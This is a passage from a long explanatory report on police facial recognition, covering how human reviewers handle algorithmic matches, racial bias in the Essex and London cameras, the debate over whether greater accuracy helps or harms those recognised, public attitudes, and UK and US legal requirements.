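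*Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments in which volunteers judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person, with help from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. The volunteers did better with the system than without it, but worse than the system did alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people found easy without help.

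The result supports using software to help people, but it counts against relying on people to catch the software's errors. A human check was supposed to be useful on most of the pairs the system got wrong. However, the volunteers weren't trained examiners and had nothing at stake.

Similarity scores can have the same effect as a stated decision. In a 2025 experiment, 149 volunteers acting as police face examiners compared a culprit's picture with three candidates that software had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates high, medium and low confidence scores, and volunteers tended to rate the high-scoring candidate as looking most like the culprit. Randomly assigned background details that hinted at guilt had a similar effect.

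Showing reviewers the match scores is especially risky in searches for Black women, because many algorithms give wrong candidates higher scores in those searches. Hiding the scores until the reviewer has decided would keep them from influencing the decision, but the reviewer would still know that the software chose every face on the list.

### Faces from other ethnic groups

People tend to recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races. *Thirty years of investigating the own-race bias in memory for faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined the results of 39 research articles, with nearly 5,000 participants. Participants were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it was of their own race. They were 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen before if it was of another race.

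Those studies tested memory, but the weakness also appears when people compare faces they can see, as a police operator does on a screen. Megreya, White and Burton (2011) report in *The other-race effect does not rely on memory* that when British and Egyptian volunteers matched faces that were all in view at once, each group was worse at matching the other's faces.

Human review could therefore widen a gap that the software has opened. The ratio between two groups' false matches after review is the ratio before review multiplied by the ratio of the shares that reviewers wrongly accept:

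gap after review = gap in the software × gap in wrong acceptances

Suppose the software returns 100 false matches for white people and 1,000 for Black people, and white reviewers accept 10% of the false matches for white people. If the 1.56 ratio from memory studies also held for matching, they would accept 15.6% of those for Black people. Police would then act on 10 false matches for white people and 156 for Black people. Review would have removed most of the false matches in both groups but widened the gap between them from tenfold to nearly sixteenfold.

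The figure of 1.56 is only a placeholder, because nobody has measured this effect in British police operators. The effect would also apply to Black operators reviewing white faces. But most British police officers are white, so any such weakness would mostly affect Black and Asian people.

Reviewers may also have trouble telling apart the same faces that the software mixes up. If both have learned mainly from white faces, both may rely on features that distinguish white people from one another and neglect those that distinguish Black people. The reviewer would then be least reliable in the cases where the software had gone wrong.

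Recruiting reviewers who are good at matching faces could help. Megreya and colleagues found that people who were good at matching faces from their own group also tended to be good at matching faces from another group.

### What specialist examiners achieve

The best evidence for human review comes from people who compare faces for courts and police laboratories. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues tested 184 people on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The professionals had up to three months and could use their usual tools. They included examiners, who make detailed comparisons, and reviewers, who make quicker ones. The study also tested super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural talent for faces.

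The score in the table is the chance that a person gives a higher similarity rating to a randomly chosen matching pair than to a randomly chosen non-matching one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

| Who compared the faces | Median score |
|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Forensic facial reviewers | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
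| Students | 0.68 |

The four algorithms in the same test scored between 0.68 (for one from 2015) and 0.96 (for one from 2017). Examiners were far better than untrained people and about as good as the best software of the time. Individual skill varied widely within every group, so a job title alone doesn't reliably indicate it.

Whether police searches get this quality of review depends on who does the review and how much time they have. British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp's report on the police inspectorate's findings. About three-quarters returned at least one possible match, or nearly 600 candidate lists a day. Examiners who need hours for each comparison could not review that many. In Robert Williams's case in Michigan, the supervisor who checked the match approved it within four minutes.

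### How officers handle live alerts

Staff review live alerts even faster, but some of these reviews have known outcomes because officers stopped the person and identified them. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The system produced 42 alerts. Staff dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to act on the other 26. Officers lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22, 14 of whom had been misidentified.

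If all 16 dismissed alerts were false, the staff caught 16 of at least 30 false alerts, or about half. This was useful, but they still let through more false alerts than correct ones. In the force's figures for the year to September 2025, officers did not stop four of the ten people the system had wrongly flagged, though the figures don't show whether they had spotted the mistake. Wrong stops fell mostly because there were so few false alerts, rather than because officers had become much better at rejecting them.

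An officer in the street has a great advantage over an operator at a desk because the person is there to answer questions or show identification. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* says that officers must have reasonable grounds before making an arrest. A short conversation can clear up most mistakes if the officer is willing to believe the answers. But Shaun Thompson's documents did not persuade the officers who held him for half an hour.

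### What British inspectors and auditors found

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its report on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches on 11 November 2026, about 11 months after the Home Office's confident statement. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's account of the report, some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Intelligence gives police something to investigate, but an officer needs more than that to justify an arrest.

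The inspectors also found that some investigators made too few further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Trained review is supposed to prevent these mistakes, but they happened after the police had reissued their training and guidance.

Before any human review, users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. An operator who compares a candidate with a blurred picture has the same poor information as the software, so careful review can't make up for a bad picture. It may be best to reject such pictures before the search. The algorithm's remaining bias also left reviewers with more errors to catch for some groups than for others.

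Pete Fussey took the inspectors' report as evidence that some investigators accept the computer's suggestions without questioning them. Ben Russell, facial recognition lead for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police were committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

The findings show that existing practice doesn't reliably protect the public, but they use words such as "some" and "a small number" rather than giving a failure rate. Most investigators may have checked their matches properly. CaraComp reports that the inspectors found police did not always log their searches, which makes the rate hard to establish. If nobody records why an operator chose one face and rejected the rest, a later reviewer can't tell a careful decision from a guess.

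The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reached similar conclusions from its own audits. In March 2026 it reported good practice and areas for improvement in Leicestershire Police's retrospective searches and Essex Police's live use of the technology. Essex had paused live deployments before the audit because it had identified possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The safeguard worked in that case, but the pause came from checking the system as a whole. An officer who looks at one alert at a time would struggle to notice that false alerts fall more often on one group.

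In its wider report in August, the office said that forces met expected standards in some areas but that "compliance remains inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Forces needed clearer senior oversight and better training and records, and had to make sure that staff understood their roles. They also needed to check that their systems were accurate and reduce the risk of bias.

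Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that audits found better data protection compliance in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches. Live deployments attract far more public attention, which may be one reason. The weaker compliance matters because every force in England and Wales runs retrospective searches, and these depend most on an operator's judgement of two still pictures. The audits did not measure how accurately operators compare faces.

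### New York's unreviewed searches

The New York City Police Department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face searches in 2025, and about a third went ahead without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), which draws on reporting by the news site Patch. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) puts the number of unreviewed searches at 8,700. The city's Department of Investigation, whose inspector general oversees the police, made 17 recommendations.

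In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, wrote to the inspector general asking for an investigation of *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) and for the results to appear in the next annual audit.

Investigators had also searched with public photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects, which department policy forbids. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), by Clare Garvie of Georgetown's law school, describes a 2017 case in New York. Detectives had a poor picture of a man suspected of stealing beer, thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, and searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. A high score in that search shows that a candidate resembles Harrelson, so somebody still has to compare the candidate with the original picture, which was too poor for the software to use.

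The NYPD's official policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), says the department's software compares probe images with arrest and parole photographs. A wrong match therefore tends to be somebody with a police record, whom a detective may find easier to suspect. The NYPD revised the policy's section on unequal impact in November 2023 to reflect major improvements in the technology's accuracy. More accurate software reduces errors, but it doesn't help much when investigators search with a picture of someone other than the suspect.

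The audit doesn't show that reviewed searches were more accurate, or how many innocent people came under suspicion because nobody reviewed a search. The city could find out by comparing how often police later cleared the people suggested by reviewed and unreviewed searches. That comparison could mislead if supervisors skipped the searches that looked easiest or most urgent.

### Which checks improve accuracy?

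More training is the usual remedy, but most of the short courses that police could offer probably don't work. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 11 professional courses and tested four, measuring the accuracy of 152 novices and 236 specialist staff before and after training. Courses of an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, although 93% of the trainees believed they had got better. A three-day course brought small gains on some tests. Short training could do harm if it makes operators more confident without making them more accurate.

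Training can still teach officers that a match isn't evidence, which is separate from teaching them to compare faces. The inspectors' findings suggest that many officers need this lesson. But officers may read a warning and still ignore it, as the arrests in American departments with such rules showed.

There is better evidence for selecting reviewers by ability. People differ so much in how well they match faces that a police force could test applicants and give the work to the best of them. Examiners' results also suggest that long training with an experienced mentor helps, though examiners may have been unusually good at the task before they began.

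Combining independent judgements helps too. Phillips and colleagues found that averaging several examiners' ratings was more accurate than relying on one examiner, and that combining one examiner with the best algorithm was better than combining two examiners. The examiners rated the faces without seeing the algorithm's score, whereas Carragher and Hancock's volunteers saw the system's answer first. Software may therefore help more if the person decides before seeing its answer. A police search can't fully copy this arrangement, because the algorithm chooses the candidates before a person reviews them.

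The value of a second reviewer depends on the same independence. Suppose two reviewers would each accept a particular wrong face 20% of the time. If they decide separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both accept it only 4% of the time. If the second knows the first's decision and agrees with it 60% of the time, both accept it 12% of the time. A lookalike will fool both reviewers more than 4% of the time, even if neither knows the other's decision. Requiring two people to agree also loses some correct matches. If each independently recognises the right face 80% of the time, both do so only 64% of the time.

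A reviewer comparing faces cannot tell a perfect lookalike from the person police are seeking, so police still need evidence that doesn't depend on the face. A supervisor's approval adds a safeguard only if the supervisor compares the pictures or asks for that evidence.

Police could measure their reviewers' accuracy by slipping searches with known answers into the normal workload. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag. With enough of these searches, a police force would learn how often its reviewers accept a wrong match, and whether they do so more often for Black women than for white men.

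## Is more accurate recognition better for the people it recognises?

More accurate recognition helps people who want to be recognised, such as a courier logging in to work, and innocent people whom the software would otherwise mistake for someone else. It is worse for people who don't want to be found, and whether that is a harm depends on who is looking for them and why. Police in Essex, a county east of London, faced this problem in 2025, when a test showed their live cameras were better at recognising Black people on a watchlist than white people.

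### Two tests of the Essex cameras

Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's own review of how the cameras affect different groups, records 76 deployments, in which the cameras scanned about 2.6 million faces and officers made 120 arrests.

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the system in Chelmsford in February 2025 by sending 188 paid actors past police vans during real deployments. At a match threshold of 55, the setting police used, the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It recognised men more often than women, and Black people significantly more often than people of other ethnicities. Jennings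 says it recognised about ten more in every hundred Black people than white people. Because the system recognised only about half of the watchlist overall, this gap made a Black person on it roughly a fifth more likely to be recognised than a white person.

The system wrongly identified six people, four of them Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. The Cambridge report, quoted in Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of at least four of the six being Black would have been about 4%. Six people are too few to measure the gap, but they don't justify the force's claim, in its summary of the study, that no disparity exists in incorrect identifications.

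The National Physical Laboratory tested the same company's software on its 2022 street videos and got a much higher recognition rate of 89%. The software recognised Black men on 94% of their walks and white men on 86%, but the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups. The rates for Black and white women were similar, at 88% and 89%, so any advantage was limited to Black men.

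The two tests disagree less than they seem to. The laboratory compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once. Its published margins of error imply that comparing Black men directly with white men would give a p-value of about 0.002, or about 0.03 after allowing for the 15 possible pairs of groups. Some of that gap arose because more Black volunteers took part on the day when the software worked best. But the laboratory's result is weak evidence that the software recognises the groups equally well, and the Cambridge test found a gap in the same direction.

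The difference between 51% and 89% matters more to the police. The laboratory's 89% came from filming on bright summer days, with watchlist photographs taken on the day of the test. Essex's 51% came from live use in winter, so it is probably the better guide to how well the system works on an Essex high street at that time of year.

### The pause and the return

Essex Police stopped deployments on 26 August 2025, but the public learned of it only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office. The force told Computer Weekly (*Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*) that it had paused because of the potential bias in correct identifications. Jennings also links the pause to three false alerts in nine days. In one of them, the system matched a side-on photograph of a missing child to a stranger with a score of 75, far above the threshold.

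Corsight told the force it had reduced the disparity, and police tightened the rules on image quality. The Cambridge researchers had suggested a threshold below 55. The laboratory's results show the effect of a lower threshold.

| Threshold | Black men recognised | White men recognised | False alert rate, Black people | False alert rate, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 92% | 83% | 0.18% | 0.00% |
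| 55 | 94% | 86% | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 1.71% | 0.00% |
| 45 | 97% | 92% | 3.52% | 0.12% |

Lowering the threshold narrows the gap in correct recognition but widens the gap in false alerts. The false alert rates are for a watchlist of 180,000 faces. With Essex's watchlist of about 2,000, the rates would be roughly 90 times lower, or about one in 5,000 for Black passers-by at a threshold of 50. These estimates are rough because only ten volunteers had a false alert at that threshold.

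Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, advised against setting the threshold above 55, because the system would miss dangerous offenders, and against setting it below 50 except in unusual cases. Lowering it to 51 would have identified 1.7% more people on the watchlist and raised false alarms by 0.23%, a trade-off Taylor thought was not necessarily worth making. The force kept 55. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* says the force is confident that this setting is equitable, with "no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes".

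Deployments resumed in April 2026. Corsight later announced 57 arrests and no false matches in scans of 353,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Essex Police's published log of 16 deployments also shows no false alerts, but it records one "incorrect intervention". A system can avoid false alerts and still recognise some groups more often than others, so this record doesn't settle the question that caused the pause.

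### Against whom is the system biased?

Suppose 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people walk past a camera, and it recognises 60 of the first group and 50 of the second. Police have grounds to look for all 110, so no innocent person has been harmed. But the system missed ten white people it would have caught if they had been Black. Similarly, if a speed camera caught speeding drivers in red cars more reliably than those in blue ones, the drivers of the red cars, though guilty, would be punished partly for the colour of their cars.

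The bias harms the victims of the missed suspects as well as the Black suspects. If the watchlist contains missing children instead of suspects, the bias disadvantages white children, because the system is worse at protecting them.

Police in Essex put both people who would benefit from being recognised and people who would be burdened by it on their watchlists, so the overall effect depends on how many there are of each. Garbett (2026) says in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that police there use the cameras mainly to arrest people for theft and don't use them to find missing people. If that is right, being easier to recognise is mostly a burden in London.

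A gap in recognition also multiplies any imbalance in the watchlist. Black people in England and Wales are 2.4 times as likely per head to be arrested. If they are also 2.4 times as likely to be on the watchlist, and the cameras are 1.2 times as likely to recognise them, they are about 2.9 times as likely to be picked out, assuming they pass the cameras equally often. Essex Police does not normally record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, because it chooses people using crime data and intelligence. That may be a fair way to choose, but without those records the force cannot say how large the combined effect is.

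The force says its past deployments show no disparity in stops or arrests after an alert. This does not address the Cambridge finding, which concerns who triggers an alert. When the county's data ethics committee asked how police made sure that interventions were equal, the force said it deletes unmatched faces within 0.4 seconds, according to minutes published by Essex County Council. Deletion protects privacy, but it prevents anyone from comparing the people stopped with the people who walked past.

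Wilding and Booth report that one possible cause is overtraining on Black faces. If so, an effort to correct earlier poor accuracy on Black faces may have made Black suspects easier to catch than white ones. Raising accuracy for everyone else to the same level would make the system fairer between groups, but it would not reduce the number of Black people it identifies.

### The argument against inclusion

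In a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Nabil Hassein, a Black software developer and activist, objected to making the technology better at recognising Black faces. He argued that police and prisons already treat Black people unjustly, and that these institutions will control any facial recognition used on a large scale. Greater accuracy would therefore give them more power over Black people, and Hassein saw no reason to help build it.

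This is an argument against increasing the share of sought people whom the system finds. It is a weaker argument against reducing false matches. In NIST's mugshot tests, most algorithms gave Black people more false matches than white people, but not more misses. The typical failure was to mistake one Black person for another, which protects the person police want at the expense of a stranger. Hassein's readers might instead assume that inaccurate software fails to see Black people, which would give them some protection.

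Hassein could reply that this is a reason to reject the technology altogether, because poor software leads police to arrest innocent Black people and good software gives police more control over Black communities. The strength of this argument depends on how many police searches are justified. Someone who thinks most of them are will see better software as an improvement, while someone who thinks many are unjust will expect it to make those unjust searches more effective.

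The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger reached a similar conclusion in 2018 without relying on a claim about race. Their essay *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* lists what makes faces different from other identifiers. People can't easily hide or change their faces, and a camera can capture them from a distance without their cooperation. The cameras are already in place and governments hold databases that link faces to names, so once the software works well, identifying anyone costs almost nothing.

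Until now, people in a crowd have had some protection because identifying them took effort. Hartzog and Selinger called this protection obscurity. Accurate software removes it for everyone, including people who have done nothing wrong but don't want the state to know which clinic, mosque or protest they visited. Hartzog and Selinger also doubted that regulation would remain effective, because each acceptable use pays for equipment and builds habits that make the next use easier. They therefore called for a ban.

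Some of what British ministers have said supports that worry. According to Computer Weekly, Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, told Tony Blair that her vision as justice secretary had been that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". She was talking about the criminal justice system, not the whole public. But live cameras scan everyone who passes to find the few people on a watchlist, so that distinction depends on rules about what police do with the scans.

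Luke Stark's 2019 essay, *Facial Recognition Is the Plutonium of AI*, objects instead that turning faces into numbers invites states and companies to sort people by how they look, and that sorting people by appearance is how racism works. More precise numbers would make the sorting more precise. Stark compares the technology to plutonium because it may have a few uses that justify the danger, but only under very tight control.

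Stark's objection is strongest against facial analysis that assigns people to a race or gender. Face matching compares one face with another and doesn't need racial categories. But a template made for matching can also hold enough information to guess someone's ethnicity, and companies in China have sold face matching and ethnicity detection together.

### Face recognition and the Uyghurs

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-western China. Many researchers estimate that the government has detained a million or more members of Muslim minorities there since 2017. Police in Xinjiang have used face matching at checkpoints, along with identity cards, phone searches and other records. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) lists the targeted repression of ethnic groups as a known use of facial recognition.

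Chinese police have also used facial analysis to pick out Uyghurs elsewhere in the country. Paul Mozur of the New York Times reported in April 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, ran software that checked 500,000 times in one month whether residents were Uyghurs. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces had sought similar technology since 2018. The companies Mozur named included Yitu, SenseTime and Megvii. Megvii makes Face++, one of the systems that became more accurate on darker-skinned women after the *Gender Shades* audit.

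In October 2019 the US government restricted exports to all three companies over their alleged role in the repression. A Huawei document that came to light in 2020 described a test of Megvii software with an alarm for Uyghur faces. Huawei said it was only a test, and Megvii said its products were not designed to target ethnic groups.

Any improvement in the accuracy of such a system harms Uyghurs in Sanmenxia. The system misses fewer Uyghurs (fewer false negatives) or mistakes fewer Han Chinese people for Uyghurs (fewer false positives), which frees police to concentrate on the people they are after. Even if an audit found equal error rates for every ethnic group, the system would still harm Uyghurs, because its purpose is discriminatory.

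The example shows that accuracy can't make a bad purpose acceptable. It shows much less about a police force that uses face matching to find a suspected rapist and has to answer to courts and newspapers. Those who favour a ban reply that the purpose of a system can change quickly while the equipment stays the same. Their best evidence is that American immigration officials searched driving licence photographs, which people had provided in order to drive. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether legal limits on the technology's use will last.

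### Whose faces improve the software?

Companies that want to improve accuracy for darker-skinned people need photographs of them, and some have used bad methods to get them. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google had collected face scans in several American cities in return for $5 gift cards. Former workers said their managers had told them to look for people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta. Some said they had been told to describe the scan as a game or to avoid saying that the phone was recording.

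Google wanted the scans for the face unlock feature on its Pixel 4 phone and said it needed a diverse sample so that the feature would work for everyone. It suspended the project and began an investigation. The aim was defensible, and face unlock is one of the uses in which better accuracy clearly helps the person recognised. But the homeless people who were approached were unlikely to buy the phone, so they bore the burden of improving a feature that benefited other people.

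IBM's use of Flickr photographs raised the same problem of consent on a larger scale. In 2018 the Zimbabwean government agreed to a facial recognition programme with CloudWalk, a Chinese company that hoped to improve its software using African faces. This made the problem of consent more serious, because citizens have little chance to refuse when a government supplies their pictures.

All of this is avoidable. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers gave informed consent to the use of their images in police tests. Informing and paying everyone costs far more for training, which can need millions of faces, than for a test, which needs hundreds. But when a company says it can't afford this and uses the photographs anyway, the people in them are subsidising its product.

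### The case for more accurate police searches

Supporters of police use argue first that more accurate software would protect innocent people. People wrongly arrested after face searches have mostly been Black, and each of them would have been safer if the software had ranked somebody else higher or returned nobody. Refusing to improve the software doesn't stop police from using it. British police kept searching with an algorithm that returned far more false matches for Black women than for white women.

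Accurate recognition also matters to victims of crime. Black people in England and Wales are about four times as likely as white people to be victims of homicide, according to the Office for National Statistics. A system that fails to recognise Black suspects would often fail Black victims, because the victim and the suspect in many violent crimes come from the same community. Hassein and others consider the harm of excessive policing but say less about the harm of inadequate protection, and many people in the same neighbourhoods suffer both.

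The alternatives to the software, eyewitnesses and people who compare photographs, also make many mistakes, and they make more with faces from ethnic groups other than their own. Policing Insight cites two standard face-matching tests with error rates of up to 32.5% and 34%. A ban on the software would not remove these human errors.

If live facial recognition replaced even a small share of stop and searches, police might stop far fewer innocent Black people. In the year to March 2024, police in England and Wales searched Black people at nearly four times the rate of white people, according to Home Office figures, and about seven in ten searches led to no further action. In London's live facial recognition deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, officers made 962 arrests and spoke to six people because of false alerts.

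However, supporters have not shown that live cameras replace police searches. Police search people for knives and drugs but use live cameras to find people already on a list, so a force can easily do both. If it does, the few false alerts are in addition to the searches. The comparison with human error has a similar weakness, because a person still reviews the software's possible matches.

More accurate software can lead to more mistakes if police use it much more. The government is increasing the number of live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. If each van scans as many people as before and the false alert rate halves, the number of people wrongly flagged would still be two and a half times as high.

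### Do the cameras reduce crime?

Facial recognition helps police make arrests. The Home Office counted more than 1,300 arrests from live deployments in London between January 2024 and September 2025, including some for rape, domestic abuse and burglary. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that eight deployments in Croydon led to 64 arrests. Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, said the same number of officers would have made far fewer arrests without the cameras.

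That is plausible, but an arrest count doesn't show how many of those people police would have found later by knocking on their doors, or how much crime the arrests prevented. The number of arrests per face scanned also varies greatly. Essex made one arrest for every 21,600 faces scanned before its pause and, on Corsight's figures, about one for every 6,200 after it.

The Cambridge researchers tested accuracy and also looked for an effect on crime in Essex. They found no noticeable impact during or after deployments, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), which campaigns against the technology and cites the result as evidence that the technology is ineffective.

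The finding counts against the claim that cameras deter crime, but an effect on crime was always unlikely to show up. Essex averaged fewer than two arrests per deployment. Taking one or two wanted people off a high street for a day would hardly change the number of offences there, and a man arrested in Chelmsford might otherwise have committed his next crime in Southend or at home. The arrests could still have been worthwhile if they stopped a few very dangerous people.

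American research is more favourable. In a 2024 study of US cities from 1997 to 2020, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found that violent crime fell more where police had adopted facial recognition. They found no sign that the technology widened racial gaps in arrests for violence. The 2022 comparison of agencies found larger racial gaps in arrests overall, but the 2024 study is better evidence because it followed cities over time. However, cities that bought facial recognition often bought other technology and changed their policing in the same years, so the software may explain only part of the greater fall in violent crime.

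A police force could get a better answer with an experiment. It could list places and days that qualify for a live deployment, use cameras at a randomly chosen half, and send the same number of officers without cameras to the rest. The difference in arrests would show how many the cameras add. Measuring the effect on crime would take many more deployments, probably across several forces.

### What do the people most affected want?

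Most people in Britain support police use of facial recognition, but Black people are more worried about it than the public as a whole. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) surveyed 3,513 people across the UK in late 2024 and included extra Black and Asian respondents. The London Datastore holds results of a police survey from 2022–23.

| Question | Everyone | Black respondents | Asian respondents |
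|---|---|---|---|
| UK: concerned about police use | 39% | 57% | 52% |
| UK: concerned about false accusations | 54% | 66% | 62% |
| London: support live use to find serious criminals | 80% | 75% | 87% |
| London: support live use to find people wanted by courts | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| London: support live use to find people at risk of harming themselves | 82% | 81% | 88% |

Black Londoners' support was close to the average when the question named a specific purpose. The gap grew to eight percentage points when the question asked about police use of innovative technology in general. Londoners of mixed ethnicity were less supportive than Black Londoners on every question, and LGBT+ Londoners were the least supportive, by 14 to 22 points. The results for Asian Londoners show that people can be both concerned and supportive. For example, someone can want police to find a murderer and also fear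 that the software will identify the wrong person.

In a national survey for the Home Office in January 2025, 64% of respondents supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. Black respondents were significantly more likely than others to oppose it (Home Office, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, 2025). Only 207 of the 3,920 respondents were Black, so estimates for them could be wrong by seven percentage points or more. Only 20% of respondents chose bias as a concern, but that share might be higher now, because the survey took place 11 months before the government published the racial gaps in the accuracy of its own police search software.

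Support was much higher among people who trusted the police completely (81%) than among those who didn't trust them at all (30%). Even among those with no trust, only 39% were opposed.

Support from a large majority doesn't show that the burden is fair, because most of that majority face little risk of a false match. People from minority groups were also more likely to say they would avoid places with live cameras, including town centres, according to the Times report summarised in Big Brother Watch's *Mass expansion of facial recognition will “perpetuate existing biases”* (2025). Avoiding these places is a burden even if the cameras never make a mistake. Opinion in the United States is similarly mixed. The Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* (2022) reports that majorities of every racial and ethnic group surveyed favoured police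 using it to monitor protests, which civil liberties groups particularly fear.

Surveys record quick answers from people who may know little about the subject, but a workshop described in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* gave 30 people a day to discuss 13 police uses of AI, with racial bias as the main concern. Fifteen were from the police, 11 represented communities and four were academics. About half belonged to ethnic minorities. All three discussion groups that returned a form on live facial recognition called it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Participants were willing to reject other tools, and all four groups that assessed software for predicting who will reoffend did so because they objected to the idea itself.

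The result suggests that people who are very familiar with racial bias in policing don't necessarily want a ban. But half the participants worked for the police, and the organisers found most of the others through a police programme on race. People who refuse to work with the police were probably missing, and they are the most likely to agree with Hassein.

### What would change each side's mind?

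If errors cause most of the harm, as people who want better software believe, wrongful arrests and stops should fall when police replace old algorithms, and fall most for the groups that had the most errors. If police switched to software with almost no racial gap and Black people still made up most of those wrongly arrested, the cause would have to be whom police search for or how they treat a match. Better software would then be worth having but would not be enough. The total number of mistakes also matters, because it can grow even as the error rate falls.

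Supporters of strict limits accept that accuracy isn't enough but think rules can control the remaining problems. Gikay wants independent approval for the most sensitive deployments, a regulator that can enforce its standards, and a single place to complain and get redress. The government also proposes police use with safeguards, and *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, a Home Office document, acknowledges the risk of bias. This position depends on whether police follow the rules. Unannounced inspections of a random sample of searches would show how often they do. If forces still ignored clear rules backed by real penalties, as many American departments have ignored weaker ones, the case for limits would be much weaker. Evidence that the benefits are small would also weaken it, because even rare harms need justification.

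People who want a ban hold two separate views, and evidence is mainly relevant to the first, which is that limits won't last and the harm will exceed the benefit. Good evidence against that view would be a decade in which a country used live cameras only for a short list of serious crimes and never added to the list, or a well-run experiment that showed large benefits for the communities the cameras scan most. The second view is that the state should not check the identity of people it has no reason to suspect. Big Brother Watch's *Stop Facial Recognition* describes the cameras as "dangerously authoritarian surveillance", and no error rate would change that judgement.

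That principle applies most clearly to live cameras, which scan everyone who passes. It applies less directly to a search that starts with a picture of one suspect, although the search still compares that picture with pictures of millions of other people. Someone could consistently support banning live facial recognition and strictly limiting searches for suspects.

Supporters of a ban should also want to measure its effects. The ban would have done little harm if police in a city that gave up face searches solved nearly as many crimes and stopped innocent people no more often. But if they relied more on stop and search or on eyewitnesses instead, some of the people the ban was meant to protect could be worse off.

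## What do laws and courts require of police?

Many rules on police facial recognition require forces to check their software for bias, or they limit whom police may look for and where. Fewer specify what evidence police need after a match, although most known wrongful arrests happened because police had so little evidence. Detroit has the strictest such rule, which bars police from arresting someone based only on a match and a photo line-up. British courts have ruled on live facial recognition cameras in two major cases but have not fully tested whether police use them in a discriminatory way. The European Union bans most live use by police but regulates searches of stored images more lightly.

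### The duty to check for bias

A case brought by Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, requires British police to find out whether their software is biased. South Wales Police cameras scanned him on a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition three months later, though he wasn't on a watchlist. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds of appeal the following year, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020).

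One of those grounds was the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. The High Court had found no breach, because nobody had suggested when the force began its trial of the software that it might discriminate. The appeal judges saw no clear evidence that the software was biased, but ruled that the force had broken the law by not taking reasonable steps to find out.

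In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) ask whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm. A passer-by can't run police software or see the watchlist, so few people could bring a case if they had to prove bias before police had to look for it.

However, the duty sets no limit on how unequal the error rates may be. As Goudie (2020) notes, the court called it a duty about process, not outcome. A force that tests its software, finds a disparity and thinks seriously about it may therefore be able to keep using the software. Police chiefs knew about the bias in the national database's software when they reversed the higher match threshold in 2024. Under this duty, a court could ask only whether they had considered the bias properly.

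Since 2022, the law in the US state of Virginia has required police facial recognition software to find at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. But a true match rate doesn't measure false matches. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's software would have met a 98% rule for every group in the British tests, despite its large racial gap in false matches. Virginia's law would prohibit such a gap only if "variation" covers false matches as well as true ones.

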